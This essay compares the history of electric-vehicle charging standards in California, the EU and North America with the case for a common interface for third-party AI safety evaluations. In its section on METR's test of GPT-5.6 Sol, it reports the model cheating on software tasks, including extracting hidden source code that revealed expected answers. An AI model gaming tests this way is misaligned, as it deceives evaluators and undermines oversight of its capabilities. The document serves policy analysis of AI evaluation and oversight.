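# EV charging standards and the case for a common interface for AI safety evaluation

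## What a charging standard and an AI evaluation interface consist of

An electric-vehicle charging standard lets a car from one manufacturer charge at another company's station. It specifies the shape of the plug, what each pin does and the signals that the car and station exchange before current flows. Early electric cars came with incompatible plugs, and regulators, standards bodies and carmakers took decades to reduce them to a few regional designs.

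Outside testing of advanced AI is also fragmented. Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models) for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and check developers' safety claims. They include the research non-profit METR, the London-based Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each developer decides what access to give them, through which software and for how long. A common evaluation interface would be a shared technical means of running tests on any developer's model and getting the results back. The charging plug looks like a precedent for it, but whether it is a good one depends first on what a charging standard and an evaluation interface consist of.

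### Charging connectors

The grid supplies alternating current (AC) and a battery stores direct current (DC), so charging requires a converter. In AC charging, the converter sits inside the car. It has to be small and light, which limits its power, so a full charge usually takes hours. In DC charging, which is used for fast charging, the converter sits in the station, where size and weight matter less, and feeds the battery directly.

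Most of the designs appear in documents from SAE International, an American association of engineers, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose IEC 62196 series covers plugs and inlets worldwide. SAE's J1772 connector, which the IEC lists as Type 1, has five contacts: two for power, one for earth and two for signals. Type 2, originally designed by the German firm Mennekes, has up to seven contacts and can take the three-phase supply common in Europe. France and Italy once favoured Type 3, which has fallen out of use.

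The Combined Charging System (CCS) adds two DC pins to an existing AC connector, Type 1 for CCS1 and Type 2 for CCS2. Japan's CHAdeMO carries only DC, so a car that uses it needs a separate AC inlet. China's GB/T standards specify separate plugs for AC and DC. Tesla's NACS, which the company opened to other manufacturers in 2022, uses the same pins for both.

| Connector | Main region | Current | Status |
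|---|---|---|---|
| J1772 (Type 1) | North America, Japan | AC, single-phase | In wide use; NACS cars can use it through an adapter |
| Type 2 | Europe | AC, single- or three-phase | EU law requires it at public AC stations |
| CCS1 | North America | AC and DC | Usual inlet on non-Tesla cars through 2024; carmakers have committed to move to NACS |
| CCS2 | Europe, India | AC and DC | EU law requires it at public DC stations |
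| CHAdeMO | Japan | DC | Established in Japan; rare on new cars elsewhere |
| GB/T | China | AC and DC, on separate plugs | National standard |
| NACS (SAE J3400) | North America | AC and DC, on the same pins | Tesla's design, now an SAE specification |

North America is the region that has not settled on a connector. According to the US government's guide *SAE J3400 Charging Connector*, by 2024 most carmakers had committed to building NACS inlets into their cars from 2025 and offering adapters to owners of CCS cars, but it was unclear whether CCS1 would disappear altogether.

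### The layers of charging

Charging compatibility has four layers, and a session can fail at any of them. The physical connector determines whether the pins meet, and the communication protocol determines whether the car and station exchange messages in the same form. In AC charging, the station signals over a pilot wire how much current is available, and the car signals that it is ready. DC charging needs a continuous exchange because the station has to match the voltage and current that the battery can take from moment to moment. CCS sends these messages as a data signal over the pilot wire, while CHAdeMO and GB/T use CAN, the data link that components within a car use to communicate. An adapter between CCS1 and NACS can be little more than metal and plastic because NACS fast charging for other makers' cars uses CCS messages. An adapter between CHAdeMO and CCS needs electronics to translate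 between their protocols.

Payment and network software sits above the protocol. It identifies the driver or the car, starts the session, meters the energy and sends the bill. It also links the station to its operator's computers, often through the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP).

The remaining layer is the right to use the station. An operator can refuse a car even if its plug, messages and payment would all work. Tesla kept its North American fast chargers for its own customers for about a decade. Opening some stations to CCS1 cars later required both a business decision and hardware, a built-in adapter called Magic Dock.

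### One evaluation, from agreement to report

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings that June. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers supply access and free usage.

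Evaluators do much of their work before they have access to the model. At METR, only the researchers directly involved learn the details of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff write up the experiments, the scoring and a draft of the report in advance. Preparation matters because access can be short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with the model, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

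OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. METR reached these through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

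METR then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks, which is used to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

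METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence for the main finding did not come from METR's own test. OpenAI then reviewed the text. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It advised readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

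### The layers of an evaluation

An evaluation like this has five layers. One is the model endpoint, the address where the evaluator's software sends prompts and receives answers. The model and safeguards behind that address matter as much as the connection. AISI asks for both the version of the model that customers will get and one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it asks to be able to switch safeguards on and off.

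The harness is the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries. It can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness. The harness is used with a task format, which specifies a test's instructions, working environment and scoring rule. Differences in format create extra work for evaluators. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes moving tests into partners' frameworks as "quite painful".

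Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or a limited view of its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). White-box access opens the full internals, including gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the model would change its output. These definitions roughly follow Charnock and colleagues, who also count access to raw chains of thought and to versions of the model without harmlessness training as black-box. By their definitions, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a black-box evaluation, even though it included the model's reasoning text.

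Two papers that set out to give the field a common vocabulary define white-box access differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes training data and development documents in it, while Charnock and colleagues put such material on a separate scale of "model information". A contract that promises white-box access could therefore be read as either including or excluding this material.

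The format of results covers what evaluators record and report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a ten-member international network of government institutes, recommends keeping every input and output, the logs of any AI model that graded the answers, the model version, the provider that served it and the exact version of the test code. Practice is uneven, and *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, blames a lack of technical standards for results that are hard to compare.

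The contract sets how long the test may last, what the evaluator must keep secret and who approves publication. Without a contract, the other layers are never used.

| Charging | Evaluation | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical connector | Model endpoint | Close: each is the point where two parties' equipment joins |
| Communication protocol | Harness and task format | Partial: both order an exchange, but a harness can also change the score |
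| Payment and network software | Format of results | Loose: both keep a record of the session, but only charging has an agreed unit |
| Right to use a station | Contract | Close: an owner can turn away a compatible stranger |
| No counterpart | Access to internals | None |

Connecting a test to a model is the part most like plugging in a car, and it gives evaluators the least trouble. With Inspect, a free evaluation framework from AISI, an evaluator who has an access key from each company can run the same test script on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing the model's name in the command. Getting access to a model's internals is much harder, and the comparison with charging doesn't help there. A charging station needs a few readings from the battery but not the car's design, while an evaluator with white-box access sees what a developer most wants to keep from its rivals.

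AI evaluation also lacks a standard unit, which is a serious gap. A kilowatt-hour is the same quantity through any connector, but METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how METR counted cheating. A shared file format would not have fixed this, since it could have carried either number.

### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

The tests described so far examine a model, while an audit examines the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Under their proposal, auditors would read governance records, check how the company allocates computing power and interview staff. The meaning of "evaluation" also varies.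 Brundage and colleagues extend it to the study of organisations, while OpenAI reserves it for a particular test and uses "assessment" for the wider judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. The narrower sense of "evaluation" is more useful here because an interface can only support tests.

A review that METR (2026) published in May shows that testing a model can miss errors in a developer's argument about its risks. Anthropic had argued, in a risk report that February, that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR read the argument together with non-public material and found, among other faults, that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that no endpoint or harness would have revealed. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own tests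 of the model, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Even that review covered only one section of one report. The audits that Brundage and colleagues envision also cover information security, models that a company uses only internally, and how it makes safety decisions. The nearest equivalent in the car industry would be a factory inspection, which no plug standard includes.

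A common interface would help more with replication, in which an outsider re-runs the developer's own tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rules. A shared task format could contain much of that documentation, but it could not oblige a developer to share the documentation or the model.

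### Kinds of standard, and what exists in late 2026

A de facto standard is a design that becomes common through adoption rather than through a rule or committee decision. A formal standard comes from a body such as SAE or the IEC, whose members agree on a text that companies follow voluntarily. A legal standard is one that a government has made mandatory by regulation, often by citing a formal standard.

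One design can pass through several of these stages. Type 2 began as one company's proposal, entered a German standard in 2009 and an IEC standard in 2011, and later became compulsory at public stations in the European Union. Tesla's car sales had made NACS common on American roads well before an SAE task force of more than 120 experts issued a first specification for it in December 2023. Governments can also make a connector a condition of funding. As of 2024, a US rule required a permanently attached CCS1 connector on every federally funded fast-charging port, but it did not apply to privately funded stations.

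Standards also differ in how much they specify. Part 1 of IEC 62196 sets general electrical and mechanical requirements but does not describe a particular plug. Parts 2 and 3 give the dimensions that different companies' products need to fit together.

As of December 2026, frontier models have no common evaluation interface. AI evaluation has something like a Part 1 and popular software for one layer, but very little else. The NAAIMES guidance covers how to choose a test, tune prompts and keep logs, but it prescribes no format and does not cover tests of agents or safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the guidance the network's first such document and says that agents will get particular attention next. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a draft for a formal international standard on AI testing, which it expects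 to be a high-level framework without detailed technical specifications.

The software framework Inspect has become a de facto standard for writing and running tests. Its companion library holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, and other governments' institutes have adopted it. METR has also moved to Inspect. Evaluators have not converged on a single harness, though. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through its own software, Codex.

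The layers that depend on permission remain unstandardised. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues found in January that the field had no common framework even for describing levels of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who do open their systems typically use custom contracts whose terms are rarely public. In May, Hurel and colleagues still listed harmonised terms and access tiers as work to be done, and Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

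*Double Blind Evals*, a paper from November 2026, reports the one notable technical advance since then, the first test of a proprietary frontier-class model in which cryptographic safeguards protected both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. The test was a single deployment, and the paper gives the next milestone as extending the method to the large clusters of machines that the biggest models need.

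## The case for an early mandate: California in 2001 and Europe after 2010

When companies cannot agree on a common interface, a regulator can choose one for them. The argument for acting early is that somebody has to replace or adapt every incompatible product sold in the meantime. The best support for this argument comes from California's decision in 2001 and the European Union's decisions after 2010. In both places, industry had split between rival connectors, the standards bodies had not resolved the split, and a public authority chose one connector.

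### California chooses between a paddle and a plug

In 1990 California adopted a rule that would require large carmakers to sell a quota of zero-emission vehicles. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, ran the programme. By spring 2001 the state had about 2,000 electric cars and 3,000 charging stations. The six major carmakers that had recently sold electric cars had used four different connectors, according to CARB's staff report *Proposed Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Regulations* (2001).

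Carmakers used two competing methods of charging. Ford and Honda used conductive charging, in which metal contacts in a plug touch metal contacts in the car. General Motors (GM), Toyota and Nissan used inductive charging, which needs no metal contact. The driver slid a plastic paddle containing a coil of wire into a slot in the car. Alternating current in that coil created a magnetic field, which drove a current in a second coil in the car.

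The companies also disagreed about where to put the charger, which converts AC to DC. Ford and Honda put it in the car, so their stations were little more than power outlets with safety equipment. Inductive systems kept most of the electronics in the station. DaimlerChrysler used metal contacts but placed the whole charger outside the car, at a list price of $8,000. Makers of inductive systems had also begun moving to a smaller paddle in 2000, and older chargers could not serve cars with the new slot. GM planned to replace 480 public chargers for free.

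The board had considered imposing a standard four years earlier, but industry urged it to wait and "let the market decide". In 2001 the carmakers were still evenly divided. SAE had published one recommended practice for conductive charging, J1772, and another for inductive charging, J1773, but endorsed neither as the standard. Its committees worked by consensus, which suits deciding how to build a plug safely but offers no way to choose between two groups of members who have each invested in a different plug.

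The board's staff compared the systems in three equally weighted categories: cost and market, consumer concerns, and future technology. Conductive charging with the charger in the car matched or beat its rivals on seven of the eight criteria that staff rated high priority. Staff estimated that a complete conductive system for a full-sized car would cost $1,900 to $2,800, compared with an average of $3,200 for an inductive one. The difference was larger for public charging, because a conductive station could cost as little as $350 when the charger was in the car. Conductive chargers also wasted less power as the battery neared full charge.

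Patents counted against the paddle. GM had developed most of the inductive technology, and although it had stopped asking other manufacturers for licence fees, staff worried that it could start again. A licence for the conductive plug cost $100,000 plus 4% of profits, but staff estimated that this would come to less than 1% of manufacturing costs.

The inductive paddle took one motion to insert instead of two, its makers offered better warranties and repairs, and about 60% of the state's public chargers were inductive. The staff still recommended the conductive system, partly because of uses that barely existed, such as sending power from parked cars back to the grid, which would have needed expensive extra components in an inductive system. They expected DC fast charging to stay confined to fleets for at least a decade, and the rule they drafted did not cover it.

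### How the Californian rule worked

The California Air Resources Board approved the proposal on 28 June 2001. Under its *Resolution 01-19* (2001), from 2006 a battery car needed a J1772 inlet and an on-board charger with an output of at least 3.3 kilovolt-amperes to earn a zero-emission credit of 1.0 or more. Large carmakers needed such credits to meet their quotas. A company could still build a car with a paddle slot, but it would have much less regulatory reason to do so. The board applied the requirement to cars because it had no authority over most charging stations.

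The rule exempted small neighbourhood vehicles, which earned less than a full credit, and cars that charged only from an ordinary household socket. It covered plug-in hybrids that charged from anything more powerful. Staff had also considered dictating where on the car the inlet should go, but dropped the idea because it could hamper design.

Ford and Honda, which already used the chosen system, gained, as did a small Californian firm that made charging equipment. GM, Toyota, Nissan and DaimlerChrysler had to redesign any car they wanted to count in full. Volkswagen and BMW were small enough in California to meet their obligations without battery cars. Staff could not give a firm estimate of the redesign costs because the carmakers would not share their product plans.

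The California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2002) includes the objections and the agency's replies. Toyota wanted the market to choose the system that best met customers' needs. The board answered that it had tried this for five years without progress, and that waiting would raise the cost of conversion. GM argued that the staff had given no overriding reason for any standard. One member of the public thought the rivalry was healthy because it encouraged companies to pay for public chargers. GM had indeed put more than a million dollars into public charging around Los Angeles. The board replied that the rivalry also forced many sites to install two kinds of equipment where one would do.

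Toyota also doubted that J1772 was detailed enough to guarantee that one company's station would work with another company's car. Staff thought manufacturers could resolve this among themselves in the five years before the rule took effect. After a regulator names a standard, engineers still have to make sure that products following it work together.

The decision ended the contest. The California Air Resources Board's press release, *ARB Amends ZEV Rule*, predicted that existing inductive chargers would stay in service but the network would probably not grow, and GM withdrew its support for the paddle in 2002. Few drivers benefited, however, because manufacturers took most of their electric cars off the road before the charging rule came into force. The board had expected about 60,000 zero-emission vehicles in the state by 2010, but carmakers fought the quotas in court and the board weakened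 them in 2003.

California is therefore good evidence that a regulator can settle a deadlock between competing standards, and fair evidence that it can choose well. Later AC standards kept the conductive contacts and the on-board charger, though SAE replaced the 2001 plug design. The episode offers almost no evidence that a common connector makes the market grow, because the market disappeared for other reasons.

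### Europe asks its standards bodies for one plug

The European Union began by asking industry to agree on standards. On 4 June 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent mandate M/468, *Standardisation Mandate to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI*, to the three European standards organisations. The mandate asked for standards that would let any electric car charge in any member state, and gave the organisations 18 months from acceptance to adopt them. At least three plugs were under discussion at the IEC, and the Commission feared that the international talks would not settle on one. It also wanted to stop national governments from each adopting their own solution.

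The serious dispute was between Type 2 and Type 3, two designs for the socket on AC charging stations. Many European AC stations have a socket instead of a fixed cable, and the driver brings the cable. The European carmakers' association supported Type 2, the Mennekes design. The EV Plug Alliance, founded by the French firms Schneider Electric and Legrand with Scame of Italy, backed Type 3. The selling point of Type 3 was a set of shutters that covered the live contacts when nothing was plugged in. French safety rules called for shutters on sockets within children's reach, and the original Type 2 socket had none. Supporters of Type 2 replied that their socket carried no current until the car and station had confirmed a connection.

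CEN and CENELEC set up a group to study the question, and it reported in October 2011. The group made several recommendations but found no consensus on a single interface, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on the deployment of alternative fuels infrastructure* (2013). The IEC's 2011 standard gave dimensions for all three AC types, so each camp could truthfully claim that its connector met an international standard. SAE had similarly documented both the paddle and the plug.

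Meanwhile, countries were building charging points. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) lists AC charging points installed or commissioned in eleven member states in 2012. Ten of the states had chosen the same design and only France used Type 3, but France had 28,000 of the roughly 56,000 points. The figures are rough, since some cover a single electricity company's stations, but they show why neither a vote by country nor a count of sockets would have settled the matter.

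The same document quotes Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, complaining that countries were either installing incompatible stations or delaying investment until Europe agreed. The Commission concluded that voluntary standardisation had "failed to deliver". But it admitted that a network built around one connector could become so expensive to change that Europe would be stuck with a poor choice.

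In January 2013 the European Commission chose Type 2 for AC charging and CCS2, then often called Combo 2, for DC. Its strategy *Clean Power for Transport* (2013), published the same day, described the lack of a common plug as one of the biggest obstacles to wider use of electric cars in Europe. The trade publication Offshore Energy reported in *EU Launches Clean Fuel Strategy* that the aim was "to end uncertainty in the market".

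The Type 2 plug that the Commission proposed was already in a published standard and in use in most of the countries that had built stations. CCS2 was less settled, and the proposal had to refer to a European standard that did not yet exist, which the Commission expected by 2014. The proposal also required equipment to be available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so that the owner of a chosen design could not use the law to overcharge its competitors.

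### From a single plug to a minimum

The 2013 proposal would have required slow charging points to have Type 2 connectors by the end of 2015 and fast ones to have Type 2 or CCS2 by the end of 2017. It did not expressly exempt existing stations. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached an informal agreement in March 2014, and the final law was less strict than the proposal.

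The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/94/EU* (2014) required chargers installed or renewed from 18 November 2017 to have "at least" a Type 2 socket or connector for AC charging and "at least" a CCS2 connector for DC fast charging. The words "at least" meant that operators could add any other connector alongside the required one. The Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament, published a ministerial answer confirming that the directive requires CCS on high-power DC chargers but does not prohibit CHAdeMO alongside it.

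The law also gave France a way to accept the result by allowing Type 2 sockets to have shutters, provided that a normal Type 2 plug still fitted. British regulations of 2017, which carried the directive into national law, repeat this permission in a schedule of *Technical specifications*. The 2017 edition of the European standard later introduced a version of Type 2 with an optional shutter, according to Genorma's *EN 62196-2:2017* (2017). That edition still included data sheets for Type 3, the losing design, although the legislature had already stopped new stations from relying on it.

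The change was less painful for French drivers than the number of Type 3 stations suggests, because Type 3 was mainly a socket on the station. A car such as the Renault Zoe had a Type 2 inlet and came with a cable that had a different plug at each end. Drivers needed a new cable, and operators had to replace or supplement sockets, but nobody had to rebuild a car. Existing Type 3 stations could stay in use, but operators gradually converted or removed them, and the design fell out of use.

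CHAdeMO declined more slowly. In the mid-2010s many European fast chargers had both a CHAdeMO cable and a CCS2 cable, so owners of Japanese cars such as the Nissan Leaf could still charge. But the law required CCS2 on every new fast charger, while CHAdeMO drivers depended on operators choosing to pay for a second cable. That gave carmakers a reason to switch to CCS2. Nissan gave its next electric model in Europe, the Ariya, a CCS2 inlet when it went on sale there in 2022. The law was not the only cause of the shift, because other carmakers had preferred CCS since before the directive.

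Tesla's case is the most revealing because the company switched to CCS2, the connector the directive required, even though the law may never have bound it. Its first European Model S and Model X cars had a Type 2-shaped inlet, and Tesla's stations sent DC through it in a way that other companies' fast chargers did not. CleanTechnica's *Standardization Of EV Charging In The EU* (2019) points out that the directive defined a public charger as one with non-discriminatory access. On that reading, a station reserved for Tesla drivers was not public, so the connector rule did not apply to it. In November 2018, Tesla announced that the European Model 3 would have a CCS2 inlet. It also added CCS2 cables to its European stations and offered adapters to owners of older cars. The most likely reason is commercial, since other companies were building CCS2 fast chargers across Europe and a Tesla with a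 CCS2 inlet could use them all.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1804 replaced the directive and has applied since 13 April 2024. It still requires at least Type 2 for AC and at least CCS2 for DC, but as a regulation it binds directly, without each country having to pass its own version. It also defines public access more broadly, covering any site open to the public regardless of the conditions of use, which makes it harder for a private network to argue that it is exempt.

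The regulation's minimum requirements go beyond the plug. New public stations must also let drivers pay on the spot without a subscription. The European Commission has since used its powers under the regulation to phase in ISO 15118, a standard for the messages between car and station. In 2025 it consulted on draft rules for full technical interoperability and reported strong support, though some respondents wanted to know exactly which new and renovated stations the rules would cover.

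| | California, 2001 | European Union, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | Inductive paddle, conductive plug | Type 2 and Type 3 for AC; CCS2 and CHAdeMO for DC |
| What the rule governed | Cars | Charging stations |
| Means of enforcement | Zero-emission credits | Duty on member states |
| Other connectors | Allowed, but the car earned less credit | Allowed alongside the required one |
| Time between decision and effect | About five years | About three years |
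| Result | Paddle abandoned; few cars left to benefit | One AC and one DC connector on nearly all new cars |

Europe is the stronger precedent. Its market was growing, so the choice of connector affected millions of drivers, and because the directive set only a minimum requirement, older cars and stations remained useful while new ones converged. Europe also shows that a mandate may need to bind only one side of the market. The directive required station builders to include a common connector and left carmakers free to choose, but carmakers adopted it too.

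### What European law already requires of AI developers

A mandate for AI evaluation would also be easiest to write in the EU, because its AI Act of 2024 already gives the Commission power over access. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work.

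For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to evaluate and to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

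Article 92 gives the Commission a strong right of access, but it does not specify a common interface. The Commission can ask for an API, but the article does not define what the API should accept or return, so each request could lead to a new negotiation over software. The article also gives no rights to METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator that the Commission has not appointed.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers more of the routine work. Developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to testing the models themselves. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched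 early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should get enough time, computing power and information, as well as access to the model, which may include its internals where the test needs it.

The Code also asks signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access should cover the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may choose to provide it through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that define it). The Code resembles M/468 more than the 2014 directive because it states what should be possible without specifying the interface.

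OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties the Code covers, whether or not a company has signed.

Two other articles of the Act bring it closer to the charging precedent. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. Under Article 41, if the standards bodies refuse a Commission request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications of its own, including for the duties of general-purpose model developers. Europe needed new legislation to make a plug compulsory after M/468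 failed to produce a consensus, but the Commission could take the equivalent step for AI without a new law.

### The argument for a mandated evaluation interface

Nobody seems to have argued outright that a regulator should prescribe one evaluation interface for frontier models. The nearest proposals, such as those of Charnock and colleagues and of Hurel and colleagues, concern levels and terms of access. The case can be built from the charging history on five premises:

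1. Developers will not converge on a common interface by themselves, or not soon.
2. Outsiders bear much of the cost of the differences, so developers have too little reason to remove them.
3. The cost of changing over rises as more developers, evaluators and governments build their own systems.
4. A workable design already exists, and a regulator can recognise it.
5. The regulator has a lever that developers cannot easily escape.

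If all five hold, the regulator should choose now, and the European experience suggests it should set a minimum requirement. Each developer of a model with systemic risk might have to maintain an endpoint that accepts requests and returns complete records, each in a published format. Authorised evaluators could use the endpoint for any model the rule covered. A developer could offer richer tools alongside it, just as a European station can have a CHAdeMO cable beside the CCS2 one.

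The argument's strongest point is that a mandate could build on existing obligations. California attached its connector to a quota that carmakers already had to meet, and the Commission could attach an interface to evaluations that developers already have to carry out or allow. Article 92 requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements for its evaluations in implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these could include a technical specification. At first, the rule would serve only the Commission and its appointed experts. But a developer that had built the endpoint for the Commission could open it to other evaluators at little extra cost, much as Tesla's CCS2 inlet worked at every network's stations.

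The record of voluntary standardisation also gives some support to the case for an early mandate. CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that received M/468, missed the original 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards on high-risk systems. Those standards cover other matters, such as risk management and data quality, but the delay suggests that requesting an evaluation standard would not produce one quickly.

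The claim of deadlock is weaker for AI than it was for charging. A car with a paddle slot could not use a conductive station at all, whereas an evaluator who meets an unfamiliar API has to write some code, and Inspect already removes much of that work. The rest is engineering work, which shrinks each time a translation layer improves. A mandate limited to the endpoint would therefore achieve little. It would achieve more if it also covered permission, by fixing which versions of a model the endpoint must offer and for how long.

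Choosing a design is also harder for AI evaluation. The Californian staff could compare prices and efficiency, and cite a laboratory test in which the improved conductive plug survived 10,000 insertions. The European Commission could pick a plug that ten of eleven countries already used. A regulator could choose request formats and logs in a similar way, because the options are few and the differences mostly clerical. It has no comparable basis for choosing a harness, because the harness affects how well the model performs. This is a reason to keep the minimum narrow and let evaluators run their own harnesses through the required endpoint.

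The Commission's warning about lock-in applies more strongly to AI, because AI testing methods change faster than plugs do. The 2013 proposal addressed this risk by letting the Commission update the technical specifications through secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. An AI rule would need that much flexibility or more, and the "at least" formula would help by letting developers and evaluators adopt a better interface before the regulator recognised it.

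The remaining difficulty is coverage. The directive's definition of a public charger may have excluded Tesla's European stations, one of the continent's largest fast-charging networks, and the gap closed only because Tesla had a commercial interest in giving its cars access to other companies' stations. The AI Act has a similar limit. It governs models that a company places on the EU market, and its recitals suggest that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the Act if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer might use its most capable model to speed up its own research for months before selling it. An interface mandated only for models on the market would not cover that model during those months, and the developer would have no comparable commercial reason to adopt the interface voluntarily.

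## The case for adopting a proven private design: Tesla's connector

Regulators in California and Europe chose a connector after industry had failed to agree on one. The US federal government also backed a connector, making CCS1 a condition of its charging grants in February 2023, but within a year nearly every large carmaker in North America had promised to switch to Tesla's instead. This switch is the best evidence for letting companies use competing interfaces at scale and having formal bodies then ratify the winner, rather than mandating an interface early.

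Supporters of this approach can point out that a committee judging a new design has only drawings, prototypes and short trials to go on, whereas years of daily use show how often a design fails and whether people can handle it. Committees also tend to include firms that have already invested in one of the candidates, which is why SAE could not choose between the paddle and the plug. The risk of adopting a private design is that it may win because its owner has the biggest business, whatever its merits.

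### Ten years of separate networks

Tesla introduced its connector with the Model S in 2012, before any production car had CCS. According to Green Car Reports, CCS first appeared in the Chevrolet Spark EV in late 2013, and the 2014 BMW i3 was the first CCS model aimed at high sales. CHAdeMO was about three years old in 2012, but unlike Tesla's plug it could not handle AC.

Tesla also built its own network of fast chargers, called Superchargers. Independent charging companies faced a circular problem, because few people would buy an electric car they couldn't charge on a long trip, and few investors would pay for stations before people had bought the cars. Tesla could treat the stations as part of the product it was selling. Other carmakers mostly left fast charging to separate operators, which installed CCS1 and CHAdeMO connectors.

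In November 2021 Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which provided $7.5 billion over five years for charging and other alternative fuels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Programs* (2026), $5 billion of this went to the National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure (NEVI) programme, which covers 80% of the cost of public chargers, mainly along highways. The law required the Federal Highway Administration, which runs the programme, to write minimum standards for these chargers. The agency's proposal, *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Formula Program* (2022), published in June 2022, would have required CCS1 connectors on fast chargers.

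Tesla's stations did not qualify for the funding because they served only Tesla's cars, through a plug that no other carmaker could use. Tesla's competitors stood to receive billions of dollars to build stations that qualified.

### Tesla publishes its design

On 11 November 2022 Tesla renamed its connector the North American Charging Standard (NACS), put the design files on its website and invited carmakers and charging companies to use them. Tesla's *Opening the North American Charging System* (2022) described the connector as half the size of CCS and twice as powerful, with a record of 20 billion miles of charging. Tesla also said that NACS cars outnumbered CCS cars two to one and that its network had 60% more NACS posts than all the CCS networks combined.

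Eighteen days later, CharIN (2022), the industry association behind CCS, published a count that seems to contradict the second figure. It used data from PlugShare, an app that maps charging stations, and found 18,880 CCS connectors and 18,405 Supercharger connectors in the United States and Canada. The two organisations probably counted different things. Tesla counted posts, and a CCS post often has two cables. CharIN counted connectors and included stations with restricted access. If Tesla had about 18,400 posts, a 60% lead implies roughly 11,500 CCS posts with an average of 1.6 connectors each, which is plausible. Federal data showed Tesla with more fast-charging ports than CCS and CHAdeMO combined, as Green Car Reports noted, but with far fewer sites than either.

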